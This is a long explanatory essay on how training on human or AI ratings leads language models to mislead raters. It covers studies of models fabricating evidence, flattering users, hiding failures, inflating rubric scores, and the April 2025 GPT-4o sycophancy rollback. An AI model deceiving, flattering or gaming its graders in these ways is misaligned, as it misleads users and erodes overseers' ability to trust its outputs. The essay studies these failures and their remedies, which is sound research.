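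The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the questions twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and once with a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded Deepseek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs in much the same way, using 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test score correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

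The raters were well qualified. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers to the questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dropped other candidates after a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model's arguments. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

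| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain their increase.

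With the general reward, 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. Correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, and wrong verdicts rose by 7.4 points. The share of outputs that are both right and approved equals half of (approval − wrong verdicts + correctness), so it rose by only (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8)/2, or 0.1 points.

The raters took as much care after the model was trained as before. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also wasn't caused by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after the training.

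Nobody had warned these raters that training might make wrong answers more persuasive, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped. They had ways to check the answers but little time to do so. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

### Why wrong outputs became more convincing

Before training, many wrong answers were easy to spot. An argument might start in favour of one answer and end in favour of the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence fitted the conclusion. One wrong argument about scientific publishing included fabricated economic figures, and a rater agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

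Training changed the programs in a similar way. The trained model's faulty programs contained fewer of the slips that raters usually look for first, and often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. They were also harder to follow, so raters had to rely more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but the rater approved it after finding an error in the untrained model's program with the first test.

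Training on approval generally removes only the faults that raters notice. Before training, raters were right to look for inconsistent arguments, because these were a useful sign of a wrong answer. Training made the arguments consistent without making the answers right, so consistency became a less reliable sign of a right answer.

To check whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions in each task. These models gave more correct outputs, and the false positive rate rose much less. In the question-answering task, this was partly because the reward didn't depend on the models' arguments. The arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. In the programming task, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether they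 were right.

### Doubts about the training set-up

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage. Without it, the models could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether the answer was right.

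The model in training also saw only the beginning of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can do little but guess, and it can earn a higher reward only by arguing better for its guess. When the critics reran the original training, each model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

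They then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues blame the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely on the missing text. Their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but the pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so nobody knows whether raters would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately.

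Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They withheld the passage to imitate supervision by human raters who don't have time to check a long article. They still consider the effect unintended because they neither told the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so. They also said that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten texts.

The reply is somewhat convincing, since many people don't check answers even when they can. But the paper never discusses the omission, although an appendix table shows that the reward models did not receive the passage. The raters in the final test did have it, so the reward model imitated a hurried rater who was less able to check answers than the real raters were.

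The measurements still show that people with the passage, three minutes and a financial reason to be right became much worse at judging this model after it was trained. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, or one as large. It weakens the programming result less, because the reward there did depend on whether the program worked, if only on two easy tests. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions had been cut short, and suggest that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they ran only small checks on this task. They accept the general risk and note that it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback.

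Nobody seems to have repeated the human test with a newer model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) still treats the work of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result. The nearest recent experiment is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which trained two Qwen3 models to change the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener and no reward for honesty, the number of invented claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. That shows newer models can learn to fabricate when rewarded only for persuasion, but the listener wasn't human and the reward wasn't a rater's approval.

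### How selection enlarges a small bias

The basic mechanism doesn't depend on any particular experiment. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus half its style, where style is anything that pleases raters without making the answer better, such as a confident tone. Quality and style vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

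The standard deviation of the reward is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's reward is on average about 1.97 above the mean. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in reward, and therefore for 80% of this gain, or 1.58. The other 0.39 comes from style, which has half weight in the reward, so style itself must have risen by 0.79.

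The winning answer is thus better than about 94% of answers and more stylish than about 79%, although nobody asked for style. If the reward had ignored style, quality would have risen by 1.77. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 would raise quality by 2.90 and style by 1.45, in the same two-to-one ratio.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, picking the best of N answers changes the trait's frequency by:

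N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. With 16 answers, U^15 is about 0.21 for an answer at the 90th percentile and almost zero for one at the median, so the effect depends on how common the trait is among the very best-scoring answers. They show that RLHF has a similar effect, with the strength of training in place of N.

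They tested this on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplified the reward models' preferences, so it made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

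Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy grows faster when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, feedback from ordinary users favors sycophancy more than ratings from paid annotators do.

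### Quality that raters cannot see

So far, the raters in the example can see the whole of an answer's quality. In practice, some of it is hidden, such as whether a quotation is genuine or a program works on unusual inputs. Suppose half the variance in quality is invisible to raters and unrelated to anything they can see. Their reward is then the visible part of quality plus half the style, and the result of picking the best of 16 changes:

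| What raters can see | Rise in reward | Rise in quality | Rise in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of quality | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Half of its variance | 1.53 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| None of it | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.77 |

Raters like style no more in the bottom row than in the top one, but style rises further there because selection has fewer other differences to act on. The reward goes up in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see progress even where there was none. The bottom row resembles the situation of a reward model that judges arguments about a passage it never receives.

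Quality can also fall. If stylish answers tend to be slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between style and quality, quality in the bottom row drops by 0.53. An invented quotation, for instance, could make an answer more impressive but less true.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses training on ratings from people who can't see everything that affects quality. In its simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log may reasonably think the installation went well, and so prefer the assistant that hid the failure to the one that showed it. The paper proves that if training on such ratings leads to worse behaviour than the best possible, the model will overstate its results, spend effort on looking good at the expense of the real goal, or both. The raters in this proof judge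 sensibly given what they see and believe, apart from some random error, so removing every persistent impression would not solve the problem.

Letting raters see the outcome before they rate may help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from customers simulated by another language model. When the customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had started to claim, for example, that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When customers learned before giving feedback whether the product met their needs, both satisfaction and value rose. Human participants also did better with the assistant trained this second way. Showing the outcome first amounts to item-level correction, and it worked here because the information came from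 outside the assistant's answer.

### Reward models and AI judges that exaggerate human taste

A reward model or an AI judge (a language model asked to compare answers) may give style more weight than people do. If the weight on style in the first example doubled from 0.5 to 1, picking the best of 16 answers would raise quality and style by 1.25 each.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of exaggeration in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then compared the two versions of each answer, with 100 pairs for each feature.

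People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many of the questions needed expertise. For lists, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much.

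For flattery, people chose the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models were close to the human figure. On these pairs, human raters as a group showed no preference for or against flattery, so replacing them with an AI judge would have introduced a bias. This is more encouraging than the result from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants rated sycophantic replies higher even when reading about someone else's conflict. But the flattery in these pairs was meant to be mild, and it concerned opinions on subjects such as modern art rather than anyone's conduct.

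The length result is close to an experiment on padding, which leaderboard votes cannot replace. When extra words were nearly the only difference, most people preferred the shorter answer, so much of their usual preference for long answers may come from what those answers contain. These raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than casual voters are.

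The reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Ordinary answers with technical terms may often be more expert in other ways too. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score the terms themselves highly, even in an answer where they add nothing. Another reason for the gap, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, is that people notice a feature more when it is almost the only difference between two answers.

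### Retraining with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with examples of the opposite pattern. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, padding or flattery, and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
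|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Lists and layout | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Flattery | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, the only two features for which disagreement fell by a statistically significant amount. The reward models had not favored lists and flattery more than people did to begin with, so training them to penalize these features risked making them favor the features less than people do.

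Closer agreement with people also doesn't help with errors that those people miss. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so we don't yet know how much padding, jargon or vagueness their method would remove from its answers. They also didn't retrain the AI judges, which had shown the strongest preference for flattery.

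## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from two statements by OpenAI. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days of the withdrawal, and Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineers' report on an outage.

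### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected a fairly subtle change, so it did not draw attention to the update. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

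OpenAI says that besides complimenting users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains each update by fine-tuning the model on examples of ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning with several rewards. The rewards reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each reward has.

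The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it has stored about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but does not explain what that reward measured.

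Changes that seem harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid reply originally earns 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.3, and with any two it leads by 0.1. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, so training starts to push the model towards flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal.

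OpenAI's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The company called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights, or the results of retraining the model with one change left out, which would show how much each change mattered. It is also unclear how much users' clicks had shaped earlier versions. In its April statement, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it uses to teach its models in general, but in its May statement it called the reward based on that feedback an addition.

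Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation as consistent with their theory that training on preferences can amplify agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to blame users' ratings alone. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They measured how often the models agreed with a user's opinions, protected a user's self-image when giving advice, and abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

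Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of these models' sycophancy came from their initial training text and the example answers that developers then trained them on.

These results can't show what happened to GPT-4o, because none of the three models was trained by reinforcement learning on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version, but the fresher data may have contributed as well as the ratings, and OpenAI has not separated their effects.

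### What the checks found

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before releasing it. The last was an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
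| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff used the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

The testers did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the subjective doubts of a few staff against good scores and apparently satisfied users, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. In its May statement, the company described this decision as "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed something its other measures had not detected.

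The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups as a sign that it was better. An update would probably do well on such a test whether it had made ChatGPT more useful or more flattering.

Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. If an update harmed one in every 1,000 of 500 million weekly users, it would harm 500,000 people, but the overall rate of thumbs-ups would hardly change.

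### How much a tester's unease is worth

OpenAI doesn't mention rewarding the model based on the testers' opinions, so the model probably had less opportunity to learn how to please them. The testers could also use tone to judge whether the chatbot was flattering people, since flattery is partly a matter of tone, even though tone is a poor guide to facts such as the boiling point of water on Everest. Their impressions were the only warning OpenAI had, and it would have lost that warning if it had taught its staff to distrust every impression.

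One correct warning doesn't show that testers' feelings are reliable. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy with 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy would then have only a 23% chance of being bad.

Even so, the testers' doubts may be enough to justify a delay. If releasing a bad update does nine times as much harm as holding back a good one, MacCoun's decision rule is to release an update only when the chance that it is good exceeds 90%. In this example, the chance is 97% when the testers are comfortable and 77% when they are not, so the company should act on their doubts even though they are usually mistaken. A few more days of testing would do little harm compared with what a bad update could do.

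OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But this research was not yet part of the release process. Much like a rater who has received a general warning, the company knew that the fault existed but had no specific test for whether this update had it.

The incident doesn't show whether a warning would have changed users' clicks, because there is no sign that anyone warned the people in the A/B test. It also doesn't show that users can't recognise flattery. Users complained about the update after its release, and their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem.

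OpenAI acknowledged in April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may have liked the compliments at first and tired of them with repetition, or a minority who disliked the update all along may have become noticeable only once everyone had it. OpenAI has not published how many users liked or disliked the update, so it is unclear which happened.

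### The new release rules

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination (made-up information), deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It would do this on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
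- let volunteers try some models early and comment on them;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The rule about blocking releases addresses the April mistake most directly, because it lets testers' doubts outweigh users' approval. Early trials may help less if the volunteers also enjoy flattery, although their comments can give more detail than a click.

In its April statement, OpenAI also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about flattery they keep enjoying. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side.

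### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the fast model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

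These are large improvements, and the results from real conversations are similar to those from the fixed test. But OpenAI trained the models on a sycophancy score, which raises the same problem as judging the April update by its thumbs-ups. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, the models may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects. OpenAI does not explain in the card who or what assigned the scores.

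The comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-4o therefore still had a good deal of sycophancy after the company restored more balanced behaviour.

OpenAI later extended its testing to conversations with people in distress. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. It also introduced new sets of test conversations.

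OpenAI still uses feedback to adjust ChatGPT's manner. Its March announcement of a new default model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says the update "directly reflects user feedback" and reduces unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. It acknowledges that benchmarks don't always reveal problems of tone, as was the case in April 2025.

OpenAI compared test results for a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with responses from an online trial. In the test conversations, scores for emotional reliance were somewhat worse than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the two methods disagreed. For this comparison, the company examined what the model wrote, which is a better check on flattery than whether users liked it.

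OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no heading for sycophancy in its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. The closest measure is a test of emotional reliance, which uses long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad responses. Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also misrepresented its work a quarter as often as Sol in coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misleading behavior toward users.

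Neither result can replace a sycophancy score, because a chatbot can accurately report that its program failed and still tell a user he was right to shout at his brother.

The Astra card describes a release rule similar in form to the one OpenAI promised in 2025. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. The tests the card describes mostly check whether a model respects restrictions and is honest about its work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing as its main methods.

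Outside research suggests that sycophancy remains common. Gubailovsky (2026), writing in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of how well-known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

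*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses a report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, usually at the first objection. The report did not give separate results for each model, so Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations in all. When he claimed to be a scientist, ChatGPT stopped telling him he was wrong.

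## Rubrics, AI critics and fact-checking

A developer who doubts that warnings will protect raters can change the raters' task instead. Raters can score an answer against a checklist, read an AI model's criticism of it, or look at evidence before they judge it. The developer can also leave the task unchanged and give less weight to choices that look biased.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists criteria for a particular question, each worth some points. One for the Everest question might award a point for stating that water boils there at about 70 °C. Neither reply earns that point, and the flat one gets no credit for its tone. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written rubrics for legal and financial questions, attributes "objectivity and style-neutrality" to this approach.

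In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with simple preferences. They recruited 51 lawyers and used 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to produce work at three levels, with depth, precision, completeness and other qualities that were excellent, good or intermediate. On each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three outputs in pairs.

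| | Rubric | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap looks far bigger in the second row because that figure pools the lawyers' judgments on each task before ranking the three levels. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison independently has a 67% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. With a 54% chance, that falls to about 64%. One lawyer's preference was therefore only moderately better than one lawyer's rubric scores.

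### Length in the legal comparisons

The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a rater who always picked the longer output would have been right much more often than the lawyers were.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. For each one, they took a pair the lawyer had already judged, kept the excellent output, and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one. If the old version had been 400 words shorter than the excellent output, the new one was about 400 words longer. The share of comparisons in which the lawyers chose the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

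Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over a coin toss. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%, and it assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it.

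The lawyers may have had good reason to favour longer work, so the result doesn't discredit preferences. A longer memo can cover more exceptions. The new versions of the weaker outputs may have been better as well as longer, or they may have been padded. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that Chatbot Arena's votes can't separate length from quality.

It doesn't show that rubrics are free of the problem either, because nobody used them to score the new versions. Rubric scores might also have risen with length, since a longer output has more chances to meet each criterion. The rubrics often failed to separate the levels as intended, with outputs from different levels earning the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Perhaps these rubrics checked for basics that all three levels contained, and better rubrics would have separated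 them more often. But if the levels differed in little besides length, the ties would be cases where length didn't bias the scores.

### Physicians and the HealthBench rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, uses 48,562 rubric criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). That review describes expense as the main drawback of expert-written rubrics.

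An AI model usually does the scoring, so OpenAI checked it by having physicians judge some of the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In each case, two to five physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and in 22.5% of cases they did not all agree. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" that often at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but by less than the 22.5% figure suggests.

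Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation left out relevant facts, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain. Better-written test questions might therefore help a little more than replacing harsh or lenient raters.

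AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. One measure of agreement, macro F1, weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 1 when agreement is perfect. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. A grader that agrees with physicians this often may share their mistakes.

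Rubrics also don't enable non-experts to judge as experts do. In *Rubricon* (2026), people without the relevant expertise judged 367 criteria from a benchmark on finance, consulting and physics. They agreed with the experts 64% of the time, an agreement score of only 0.281 after correcting for chance.

### When a model trains on the rubric

A chatbot trained to score well on rubrics can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader awarding the points. Three stronger models then checked the grader's work.

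With a weak grader, a growing share of the new points was undeserved. In medicine, the share of new points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied.

Even the better grader did not solve the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the trained model's answer was better on 85.8% of questions when judged by the rubric, but that AI judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers packed with claims, and these were less accurate and less concise. In the Everest example, a reply that mentioned both 70 °C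 and 85 °C could earn the point for 70 °C unless another criterion penalised 85 °C.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical advice, where the trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. Two AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing, so rubric training does not always make answers worse. All of these overall verdicts came from AI judges, which have their own biases, and people might have chosen differently.

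Rubrics can stop raters from rewarding a confident tone but still reward length. Criteria that deduct points for errors and padding should help, but someone has to anticipate the errors.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

An answer can also get a high rating because it looks clean and the rater finds nothing wrong. AI critics are meant to prevent this by pointing out faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early one, CriticGPT, which OpenAI based on GPT-4 and trained to review code written by ChatGPT.

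The researchers measured how many faults CriticGPT found by paying contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and could run the code and look things up. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred the AI reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

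CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how many comments it made. When it made more, it caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones, much as a stricter rater rejects more answers, both wrong and right.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review and edited it improved on this trade-off, finding about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone but inventing fewer. They often deleted its comments, so they weren't simply approving its work. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred these joint reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

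McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the criticism beside it and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without the criticism, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out. Some of the second raters may also have believed a criticism that was wrong. The experiment can't show how often that happened, because there were no known bugs to check the criticisms against.

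The researchers assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and so to a better chatbot. They noted that a critic might remove some human biases and add new ones. If the critic always made the same mistake, all the raters who used it could come to share it.

### Help that misleads raters

A fluent criticism is a second text for the rater to judge, and it could mislead her just as the original answer did. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check single sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI assistant searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

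The researchers were most interested in 280 sentences on which the assistant had little confidence, because those are the ones a developer would want people to check. The assistant was right about only 60% of them. When it was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

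The instructions had warned these raters that the summary and evidence could be misleading and that the verdict was only a prediction. The warnings did not prevent the harm. They may have reduced it, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

The problem persists with more recent models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into steps. The table shows the verdicts of groups of three raters with and without help.

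| | Three suggested answers | Task divided into steps |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

People corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes when they had the help, although the first row shows little difference. Correcting those mistakes is the main reason to have people check the model's work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, but the pattern is the same as in the Google DeepMind experiment.

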